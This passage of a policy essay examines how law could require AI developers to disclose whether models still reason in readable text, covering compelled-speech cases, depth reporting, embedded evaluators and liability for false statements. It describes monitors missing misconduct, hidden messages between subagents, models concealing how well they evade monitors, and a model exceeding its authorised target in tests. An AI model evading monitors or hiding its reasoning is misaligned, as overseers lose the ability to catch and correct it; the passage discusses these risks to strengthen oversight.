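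These provisions concern testing, approval and liability, and none of them mentions chains of thought or latent reasoning. They could still reveal whether a model's reasoning remains in natural language. An evaluator working inside a company could see the model's design and its raw reasoning, and an official deciding whether to approve a model could ask about both. Deployers and users would learn the answers only if the official published them.

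### The objection to compelled speech

A law requiring developers to describe how their models reason would probably face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Whether the challenge succeeded would depend largely on what the law required developers to say.

The leading case in favour of disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the state to require lawyers to disclose this. Under that ruling, governments may make businesses add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Some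 appeals courts have accepted other purposes. In 2014, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a requirement that meat labels show the country of origin.

Courts have been less willing to let states make companies take a position on a disputed subject. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a California law requiring certain pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The information was factual, but it was controversial and was not about the clinics' own services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the state was compelling the companies to give opinions on contested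 questions.

A rule about model reasoning could require developers to report facts or to give opinions. A developer could answer with a number if the rule asked how many serial steps the model can take between readable tokens, counted by a specified method. Saying whether the model's reasoning is trustworthy would mean giving an opinion on a matter that divides researchers. Whether monitors catch less than they did with the previous model would be closer to a factual question if the rule named the test to use. Researchers disagree about what the number of serial steps proves about safety, but a developer could report it without endorsing any view on that.

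The problem would remain even if developers sent their answers privately to a regulator. California had required online businesses to prepare reports for the state, and in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) the same appeals court treated those reports as compelled speech. But the businesses had to give their own views on whether their services might harm children, which is much more than describing a design.

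The most relevant pending case concerns training data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech, was too vague, and took the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle the constitutional questions.

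The trade secrets argument may be the more serious threat to a rule on disclosing reasoning. A summary of training data can be vague and still comply, but the number of times a model runs its layers is a specific engineering choice that rivals could copy. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting developers give exact designs to officials in confidence, or by asking for a design's measured effect instead of the design itself.

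The federal government has partly sided with developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The order cannot strike down state laws, but it makes federal lawsuits against them more likely.

### If a developer changed its design and said nothing

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer releases a model that feeds its internal states forward. The model still writes fluent English, and the developer's app shows users an unlabelled summary of that text. The company says nothing publicly about the design.

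If a developer moved its model's reasoning out of natural language and showed users a summary, its transparency reports in California and New York would still list English and text. Its risk assessments might mention weaker monitoring, if it had tested for that. In Europe, the AI Office could find out about the design from the company's report or by asking, and businesses building on the model might receive a sentence about its architecture. The FTC could object to the summary if users took it for the model's own words, but probably not to the developer's silence about the design. Shareholders might hear about the change if it threatened profits. A hospital in Ohio that bought the model through a supplier would have no legal right to hear about the change from anyone.

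| Law | Who must be told | What | Gap | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public, and state officials in confidence | Output languages and modalities; large developers' frameworks and catastrophic risk assessments; serious incidents | Reasoning modality, summaries and hidden tools, unless they bear on catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and state officials | Much the same as in California | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
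| EU AI Act | Officials who ask, and businesses that build on the model | Architecture; for officials, also key design choices | Users; any set measure of depth; the accuracy of summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FTC Act | Consumers, if they would otherwise be misled | Whatever would correct the false impression | Silence about the design | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
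| Securities law | Investors | Material risks to the business | Facts that matter only to deployers or users | Damages and fines, and prison for wilful fraud |

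## What a disclosure duty would contain

Legislators would have less reason to fill the gaps in existing law if developers voluntarily reported changes in their models' reasoning, as some already do. Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's two main rivals, have made admissions similar to OpenAI's about Astra. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Google has called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

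The industry also has its own norms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability results once standard tests exist. It also advises them to prefer designs that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, unless other considerations override this preference.

### Why silence is not always read as bad news

Economic theory gives some support to leaving disclosure voluntary. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, nearly every seller will choose to disclose. Suppose four developers have monitors that catch 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their models' misbehaviour. Buyers know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 60%, for each. The developer at 90% therefore gains by publishing. Buyers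 then assume 50% for the other three, so the developer at 70% publishes too, followed by the one at 50%. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers can then infer that its figure is 30%.

The chain of disclosures stops early if publishing does a developer enough harm. Suppose publishing would also give away a trade secret, so a developer would publish only if doing so raised buyers' estimate of its monitor by more than 15 percentage points. The developer at 90% gains 30 points and the one at 70% gains 20, so both still publish. The developer at 50% would gain only 10, because buyers would assume 40%, the average of the last two, if it stayed silent. It therefore doesn't publish, and buyers can't tell it from the developer at 30%.

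Buyers also need to know that the developer has the information. If a developer publishes no results, buyers can't tell whether it never tested its monitors or tested them and got bad results, so not testing can be the safest choice for the developer.

Voluntary disclosure also works only if buyers notice when a seller leaves something out. The economist Alan Mathios found in 2000 that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings carried them voluntarily and most high-fat ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory, which suggests that many shoppers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat. Chatbot users are unlikely to be better at noticing when a system card doesn't say whether a model's reasoning remains in natural language.

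Even an attentive buyer has trouble comparing AI developers, because there is no common scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

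Astra's release fits the theory only in part. Researchers feared the worst about its looping, and Pachocki responded with a range that ruled it out. He gave no exact figure, perhaps because rivals could have learned from it. The theory doesn't explain why OpenAI volunteered the bad news that monitorability had fallen. Professional norms probably played a part, since Pachocki had co-written the request for such reports. OpenAI then faced two senators' letters and a burst of alarmed press coverage. A rival that had run no tests would have had nothing to publish and fewer questions to answer, which is a good reason to make both testing and reporting compulsory.

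### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman want all leading developers to report the same five indicators. In the July 2026 version of their proposal, they asked for outside access to chains of thought and four measurements. By November they had added details of the model's architecture, because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 | Audit result for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
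|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility score for each type of task | 18 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test | 19 or 20 for each kind | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | 19 | Partial |
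| Uplift | How much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning | 16 | Full |

The indicators were chosen from 21 candidates. Each candidate was scored from one to five on five criteria: how informative it is, whether a proven way to measure it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to it. The highest-scoring candidate for each condition that monitoring depends on was generally selected.

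Davies assigned the scores, a co-author reviewed them, and about ten researchers gave their opinions. Nobody scored the candidates independently, and the scale defined only the top and bottom marks, so small differences in score mean little. For example, the detection rate in tests scored 19 points and a count of real incidents in which models evaded monitors scored 18, so a regulator might reasonably ask for both.

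A law can compel developers to report what they would rather keep private, so their willingness to disclose should count for less in a statute than in a voluntary scheme. Removing willingness as a criterion doesn't change the list, although uplift still only ties with its nearest competitor, and the gap between access and architecture narrows from five points to three.

The law could ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, an indicator that Davies and Bearman left out. They describe such training pressure on the chain of thought as the best-documented cause of obfuscated reasoning, but gave it only 12 points, largely because outsiders can't verify it and developers guard the details of their training. A legal duty would strengthen the case for this indicator, because an investigator with the power to demand training records could check the developer's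 answer.

Davies and Bearman audited the three companies' system cards and research up to mid-October 2026. No developer had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one, so they conclude that reporting all five is feasible. The marks support the weaker conclusion that developers can measure these indicators, but none has shown that it can report them all thoroughly at every release. All three companies earned full marks for uplift, which OpenAI first reported in a system card in March 2026, but only partial marks for everything else. A partial mark could mean that a company had tested only one type of task, or had published the result in a research paper instead of a system card.

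Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to a known benchmark. But a developer that chooses its own test can choose the one that gives the best result. If five reasonable tests gave detection rates of 50%, 58%, 61%, 66% and 79%, publishing only the 79% would make the monitor look far better than it is. A regulator could require the developer to name its test in advance, and to repeat the old test whenever it adopts a new one. Readers could then see whether a higher score came from the model or from the test.

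Legibility scores could also tempt developers to train chains of thought to "look nice", which the Frontier Model Forum advises them to avoid where they can. Publishing monitors' detection rates beside the scores would offer some protection, because readers would have reason to question a model whose reasoning became clearer while monitors caught less.

### Depth reports and a published policy

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for developers to report the rough variation in opaque serial depth across their most capable models, and for outsiders to verify the figures. Ideally, developers would report both the greatest depth among models in more than trivial use and the depth of typical models.

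Measuring depth can miss some kinds of hidden communication. For example, two agents might exchange information through a shared memory of internal numbers that no person could read, and this might add little to the longest chain of computation. Redwood therefore wants developers to describe in general terms how their agents communicate.

About every six months, developers would also publish their evidence on how design and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.

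In the last part of the plan, each developer would publish a policy on architecture explaining which designs it thinks could damage monitorability, what evidence would persuade it that a particular design does not, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants developers to indicate how much they invest in the riskier designs, for example by giving the rough share of their research computing that goes to them.

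A policy of this kind could have included a promise from OpenAI not to let monitoring degrade past a stated limit, so that outsiders could tell how close Astra came to it. A precise policy would also help a court, because if a developer publicly promised to keep depth below a certain level and then exceeded it without telling anyone, readers could argue that the promise had become misleading.

Developers will object that depth is a trade secret, and Redwood admits that its plan would reveal some intellectual property. It suggests that developers state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculating both in the same way. A developer might report 1.75 times the depth of an otherwise similar 80-layer model. A rival couldn't tell from this whether the new model had 140 ordinary layers, ran 20 of its 80 layers four times, or ran 60 of them twice. The rival would learn that the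 developer thought extra depth was worthwhile, which is useful to know but much less useful than the design.

### Rules that go further than disclosure

Even a perfect disclosure rule would let a developer abandon readable reasoning as long as it admitted doing so. In 2025 Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, examined ways to prevent this. Their report, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that the choice depends on the "monitorability tax", by which they mean the cost to developers of keeping models monitorable compared with the benefit to society. (OpenAI uses the phrase more narrowly, for extra computing alone.)

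*On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's authors, describes how a government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought, or refuse to buy models that fall below a set standard. If companies might move their research abroad to escape the rule, the United States and China might need an agreement.

Keeping reasoning in text could be expensive. In an informal survey, technical AI safety people estimated how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI reached general human ability. The median answer was ten times, though respondents disagreed enormously. At that rate, a job that cost a company using neuralese $1 million would cost a rival that kept to text $10 million. The person who ran the survey guessed that coordination would probably fail if the gain exceeded about three times. A temporary ban on neuralese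 could also backfire, because companies might devote much more computing power to the new designs as soon as the ban collapsed, causing a sudden jump in capabilities.

These are guesses about designs that nobody has shown to work at scale. The looping experiments that Raschka describes saved only 7 to 18% of training computation. A disclosure rule would produce better evidence, because reports of depth, monitorability and performance would show what developers gain from less readable designs and how much harder those designs are to oversee. Legislators could then decide whether to ban such designs with some idea of the ban's drawbacks.

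Shah and Dragan, whose 2026 essay Davies and Bearman summarise, favour an intermediate rule that would require developers to show that any departure from the chain of thought does not reduce monitorability. Astra might have failed this test if its reported looping counted as a departure, since its monitorability fell and OpenAI was still investigating why.

Government purchasing could be the easiest place to begin. An agency could make disclosure a condition of its contracts without a new statute, though the condition would bind only developers that wanted those contracts.

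### Fixed questions and a catch-all

The law could require developers to disclose everything material about how their models reason, or to answer a list of questions. A general standard is better at covering practices that drafters don't foresee. Few people drafting a list before June 2026 would have asked whether a developer secretly made its model worse at certain jobs, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable 5. But a general standard would leave each developer to decide what a reasonable deployer would care about, and two developers with the same model could reach opposite conclusions about what to disclose.

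Requiring developers to answer the same list of questions would make their answers comparable and show what they had not tested. For example, a developer that never checked how many cases of misconduct its monitors missed would have to write "not tested". Buyers would no longer have to guess whether a developer that said nothing had anything to report.

Under US securities law, companies answer the SEC's fixed questions, and Rule 12b-20 requires them to add any further material information needed to keep those answers from being misleading. A similar rule for AI would bar a developer from answering "yes, the model reasons in text" without disclosing that it had quadrupled the number of loops. Developers would have to add information only where an answer would otherwise mislead, so they wouldn't have to guess at everything a customer might want to know.

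The length of the list also matters. OpenAI's system card for Astra has about 247,000 characters, or perhaps 40,000 words, and would take more than two and a half hours to read. Adding a chapter on reasoning would help few readers other than specialists. A one-page form at the front, with references to the supporting evidence, would keep the detail available without making a hospital's purchasing manager search through it.

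### When a report would fall due

Davies and Bearman suggest a report every quarter or at each model's release. Release is a natural deadline because deployers decide then whether to switch. According to TNW, signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to send the AI Office their report on a model by the time it reaches the market. A quarterly report alone could arrive too late. If one had been due at the end of September 2026, deployers could have used Astra for almost four weeks before reading it.

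Disclosure at release would come too late for some purposes. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* page also summarises research on internal AI systems, which found that companies use their most powerful models for months before releasing them. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so officials would have learned nothing about it from a duty that began at release.

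Redwood's plan covers internal models at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This threshold would exclude most small experiments but include a prototype that could cause serious trouble. Redwood also points out that a company can drop a design more cheaply early in its development. Developers would reasonably object to publishing details of unfinished research, but they could give these to officials in confidence and publish only the range of depths. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes one standard for reporting internal risks under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, which could save companies from writing three versions of the same report.

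Some changes should trigger a report whenever they occur. Redwood suggests a new review when a design or training method significantly increases depth. The rule would need a numerical threshold and a fixed baseline. Suppose the threshold were a 25% increase over the previous version, and a developer raised depth by 20% five times. No step would trigger a report, but the last model would be about 2.5 times as deep as the original. If the rule instead compared each model with the last depth the developer reported, the second step would trigger a report, because depth would be 44% above that figure.

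Developers should also have to report a large fall in detection rates, because a model may become harder to monitor as it grows more capable, even if its design doesn't change.

Developers can update system cards quickly. Within four weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI corrected a set of health results in the system card after finding a misconfigured test, and added appendices on two more models and its always-on agents. But a deployer that read the card on launch day would have learned of these changes only by checking it again. A duty could require the developer to notify customers when it changes an answer on the form.

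### Public answers and confidential ones

Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share safety methods in private, so they learn from each other's public documents. Outside scientists also have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

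Europe relies more on confidential reports. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work. TNW observes that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops reasoning in text. An official reading them might see that a model had cheated, but not whether its reasoning had given any warning.

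Raw reasoning is the hardest thing to share. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should receive all of it. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company. Their version is easier to defend, because a rival that wants to train on the reasoning might get it from any customer who has the full text. A hospital could get much of the benefit of full access from an accurate error rate and the right to have an evaluator investigate a serious mistake.

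Developers have already accepted some access of this kind. In a pilot assessment, METR received raw chains of thought from the companies whose models it assessed. Google has said it may share raw chains of thought for a specific purpose, and Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment. Anthropic also warns of a high risk of accidental leaks, so a regulator that collects exact designs would need security adequate to that risk.

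Trade secrecy is a strong objection to publishing a model's exact design or raw reasoning, but a weak one to most other disclosures. Competitors could copy very little from a relative depth figure, a detection rate or a statement that customers see summaries. Developers could give officials the design in confidence, and give deployers logs of their own requests along with results for the settings they use.

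### A specimen form, filled in for Astra

A short form could cover all three kinds of fact. In the table below, the sample answers describe an invented model, and the last column lists what the public could learn about Astra.

| Question | Specimen answer | Public record on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model write out its reasoning, and how often is the text nearly empty? | Yes. Nearly empty on 4% of test tasks | Yes. Nearly empty more often than with Sol |
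| How deep is it, compared with a named open model and with the model it replaces? | 1.75 times the open model. The old model was 1.0 times | "Within a factor of two of GPT-4". No comparison with Sol |
| What share of misconduct do monitors catch at the most popular setting? | 70% with the reasoning and 50% without. Old model: 85% and 45% | Monitors generally did worse than on Sol with the reasoning, and better from actions alone |
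| Do customers see the original reasoning? | No. A second model writes a summary | No. A summary on request |
| How often are summaries missing or misleading on long tasks? | 3% missing. 10% of misconduct lost from the rest | AISI found up to 80% missing on long cyber tasks. No figure for accuracy |
| Which tools or other models can act out of sight? | Web search and three subagents. Full log on request | Search and code records available. Messages between subagents encrypted |
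| Can the provider replace the model or change its behaviour for some users? | Yes. Another model answers flagged requests, with a notice | OpenAI can make Astra refuse more for users it flags as high risk |

Most questions on the form have at least a partial answer, but a deployer would have had to collect them from a very long system card, several guides for programmers and a social media post. Even the answer about flagged users is incomplete, because OpenAI's safety overview describes the adjustment without mentioning whether OpenAI notifies those users.

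Two important numbers are missing: Astra's depth relative to Sol's, and the accuracy of Astra's summaries. OpenAI could calculate the relative depth from the two designs and estimate the accuracy by repeating its monitorability tests on the summaries.

The form would also put good and bad news side by side. OpenAI told customers in its launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A customer deciding how much to delegate would want to see the test result, that qualification and the fall in monitorability together.

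The depth figure could have either weakened or strengthened the case for concern. If OpenAI had reported that Astra was 1.1 times as deep as Sol, much of the alarm about its design would have looked excessive. If the figure had been close to four, the maximum consistent with Pachocki's comparison, officials would have had a strong reason to ask for notice before the next increase.

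## Checking disclosures and penalising false ones

If OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was 1.1 times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol, its customers could not confirm the figure. Even a very large penalty for false answers would do little to deter a developer that knew no outsider could check them.

### Checking a claim without publishing the design

The most direct way to check a depth figure is to have an outside evaluator read the model's specifications in confidence. The evaluator could work at the developer's offices, count the steps using a published method, do the same for an open-weight model and publish only the ratio of the two counts. The evaluator would also have to confirm that the specifications describe the model customers use, for example by comparing them with the code that runs it.

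Redwood Research thinks evaluators might not need to see the architecture. They could instead interview employees and give them a private way to report that the company had lied. An interviewer could ask several engineers the same questions separately, so a false answer would go undetected only if they all told the same lie.

Interviews with staff are more likely to expose a false disclosure when more people know the truth. Suppose 20 engineers know a model's design and each has a 10% chance of exposing a lie about it. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will speak up. If only three people know, the chance is 27%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chance among the 20 is probably lower. Interviews are still a better check on a widely used model than on a secret prototype, because more people know how the widely used model works.

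Evaluators already gather evidence in this way. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

Employees need legal protection if they are to contradict their employer. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The act might not protect an engineer who told METR that a published depth figure was wrong. A disclosure law could extend the protection to reports to approved evaluators, and to engineers who know the design but don't work on safety.

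Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders can't reproduce a developer's scores for legibility, faithfulness or monitoring without the raw chains of thought. The evaluator should also choose which chains to read, because a developer could leave out the unreadable ones. If 1% of a model's chains are unreadable, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of them, and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

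Evaluators can also rerun the developer's tests, but they have to allow for chance. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 70% of 200 test cases, and an evaluator using 200 new cases gets 64%. Two properly run tests of that size could easily differ by up to 9 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is little evidence that the developer's figure was false. If each test had used 2,000 cases, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points, and the developer should have to explain the difference.

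A rerun under ordinary conditions would not show how well a model can hide misconduct when it tries. Redwood Research suggests making the test harder in stages. Evaluators would first tell the model to carry out a harmful side task without the monitor noticing, then search for instructions that help it succeed, and finally train it to evade the monitor. The training matters because the model might otherwise conceal how well it can evade the monitor. Evaluators could also study real cases of misconduct and look for the largest reasoning steps that the model did not write down.

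The monitor used in the test may also be better than the one that protects customers. Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose any important difference between the two. An evaluator with access to both could check for differences by running the same cases through each.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting outsiders do some of this work in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or rivals, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions.

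Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed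 an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from that review, and METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's work is the most relevant to disclosure of how models reason. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine the company's controls.

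OpenAI set tighter terms than Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought, and says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it found one reasoning without text, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

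Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can therefore keep an awkward interview that Apollo cannot confirm out of the report by refusing to attest to it, although Apollo can disclose the refusal. If OpenAI does attest, a regulator could hold the company to that formal statement more easily than to an engineer's recollection.

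OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a false description of a model, which the company could correct the same day.

Many safety researchers said OpenAI's new AI safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it does not meet that pledge.

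A financial auditor is in a much stronger position. A US public company must file audited accounts every year. If it withholds records the auditor needs, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, and the company will then struggle to meet that requirement. Federal rules bar auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and require the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years.

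| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor of a US public company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models and records for six weeks | Records needed to support an opinion |
| Payment from the company | None | None, though OpenAI covers computing | Yes |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | The company cannot redact the opinion |
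| Legal duty to admit the outsider | None | None | Yes |

The AI evaluators have a smaller financial conflict of interest than Enron's auditor did. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to models.

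In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic partly answers the worry about friendships, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. It does not answer the worry about authority, because an evaluator that the company can dismiss may hesitate to publish a finding that would get it dismissed. A law could require large developers to admit a qualified evaluator, and let them end the arrangement only if they replace the evaluator and tell the regulator why.

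### Audits instead of arguments on social media

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had since joined OpenAI, argued for such a law during the dispute over Astra's design. He complained that people were settling difficult technical questions on social media with almost no reliable information. He compared this to investors arguing online about every public company's finances instead of reading audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to scrutinise developers' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

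Ball thought OpenAI was not "doing neuralese", and an audit could have helped the company prove the claim false. OpenAI's reassurances all came from its own staff, whom many critics did not trust. Those critics would have found it much harder to dismiss an outsider's statement that Astra was, say, 1.3 times as deep as Sol.

But the outsider would have needed to be inside OpenAI already, because the company released Astra two days after the first press report about its design. By comparison, the largest US companies have 60 days after the end of their financial year to file audited accounts. This is a good reason to have evaluators working inside developers all year instead of calling them in when a dispute starts.

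Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risks that people most want audited. Her objection is decisive against auditing whether a model is safe, but weaker against auditing how deep the model is, how many reasoning summaries are missing, or whether a second model writes the summaries. Auditors could start with those, though people would still disagree about what the figures meant.

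Financial audits also fail quite often. In 2023 the US audit regulator found that in 46% of the audits it inspected, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The regulator chooses many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. AI evaluators need to be inspected too, but they do not yet have a regulator of their own.

### Sorting the statements

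Once an evaluator finds a statement wrong or misleading, the next legal question is what kind of fault it involves. The statements and facts in the table below are invented.

| Statement | What was really the case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Users see the model's original reasoning" | A second model writes a summary, as the developer knew | False fact |
| "Our model reasons in plain English" | It writes in English, but a new design lets it do far more between words, and monitors catch less | Half-truth |
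| "Monitoring remains effective" | The developer's own tests showed detection falling from 85% to 70% | Misleading opinion |
| "Reasoning you can feel good about" | Nobody could test this | Puffery |
| "Our monitor caught 70% of test cases" | A hidden software fault inflated the score, and careful staff missed it | Honest error |

The same statement can belong in different rows depending on the facts. "Our model reasons in plain English" would be a false statement of fact if the model's notes were mostly gibberish on long tasks. It would be acceptable if the notes were readable and the model depended on them as much as the previous model did.

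Under *Omnicare*, the statement "monitoring remains effective" would mislead if the developer had not tested for a decline, or had found a steep one. "Effective" has no agreed threshold, so the statement looks like puffery, but "remains" compares the present with the past. A fall from 85% to 84% would not make the statement misleading, since an honest person could still hold the opinion. The developer could avoid the problem by printing the earlier and current figures beside the statement.

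A real case is harder to classify. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

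The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not a false statement of fact. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. That doubt was important to readers who cared whether the speed-up had reached two, and "roughly two" would have been more informative. The sentence is best treated as an opinion that sounded firmer than the evidence allowed. It is uncertain whether a court would find it misleading, because the company believed it.

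Honest errors can be hard to tell from careless ones. The same August report disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If Anthropic had described its safeguards as complete during that time, it would have been wrong but not dishonest. Whether the error was careless would depend on how often the company tested the classifier and whether a reasonable test would have found the gap.

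### How much fault to require

Suppose three developers each report a detection rate of 85% when the real figure is 70%. The first developer's test had a defect that no reasonable check would have found. An employee at the second copied last year's figure without checking it. An executive at the third saw the new result but reported the old one. Strict liability would penalise all three, because it does not depend on fault. A negligence rule would penalise the second and third for failing to take reasonable care. A rule requiring scienter, meaning knowledge or recklessness, would penalise only the third, unless the employee's carelessness was bad enough to count as reckless.

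Strict liability suits simple facts that the developer controls, such as whether customers see a summary or whether another model may answer their requests. The developer could fairly be liable for a wrong answer about these facts even if nobody meant to give one, because it can check them easily and a customer would find it very hard to prove what its staff knew.

Strict liability is a poor standard for measurements such as detection rates and legibility scores, because it would penalise developers for bad luck in sampling. The most careful developers run the most tests, so they would have the most figures that could turn out wrong. Negligence is a better standard. A regulator could ask whether the developer followed the method it had named, checked its software and reported the results it got.

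Developers should be penalised for false voluntary statements only if there was scienter, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Pachocki compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's within hours of the first press report. Few executives would reply so quickly if an innocent mistake could cost the company millions, and the public would have been worse off without his answer.

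Requiring scienter for every false disclosure would reward ignorance, because a developer that never tests its monitors can't know that they have got worse. This is another reason to make the tests compulsory and apply the negligence standard to their results.

### Who could sue, and what they would have to prove

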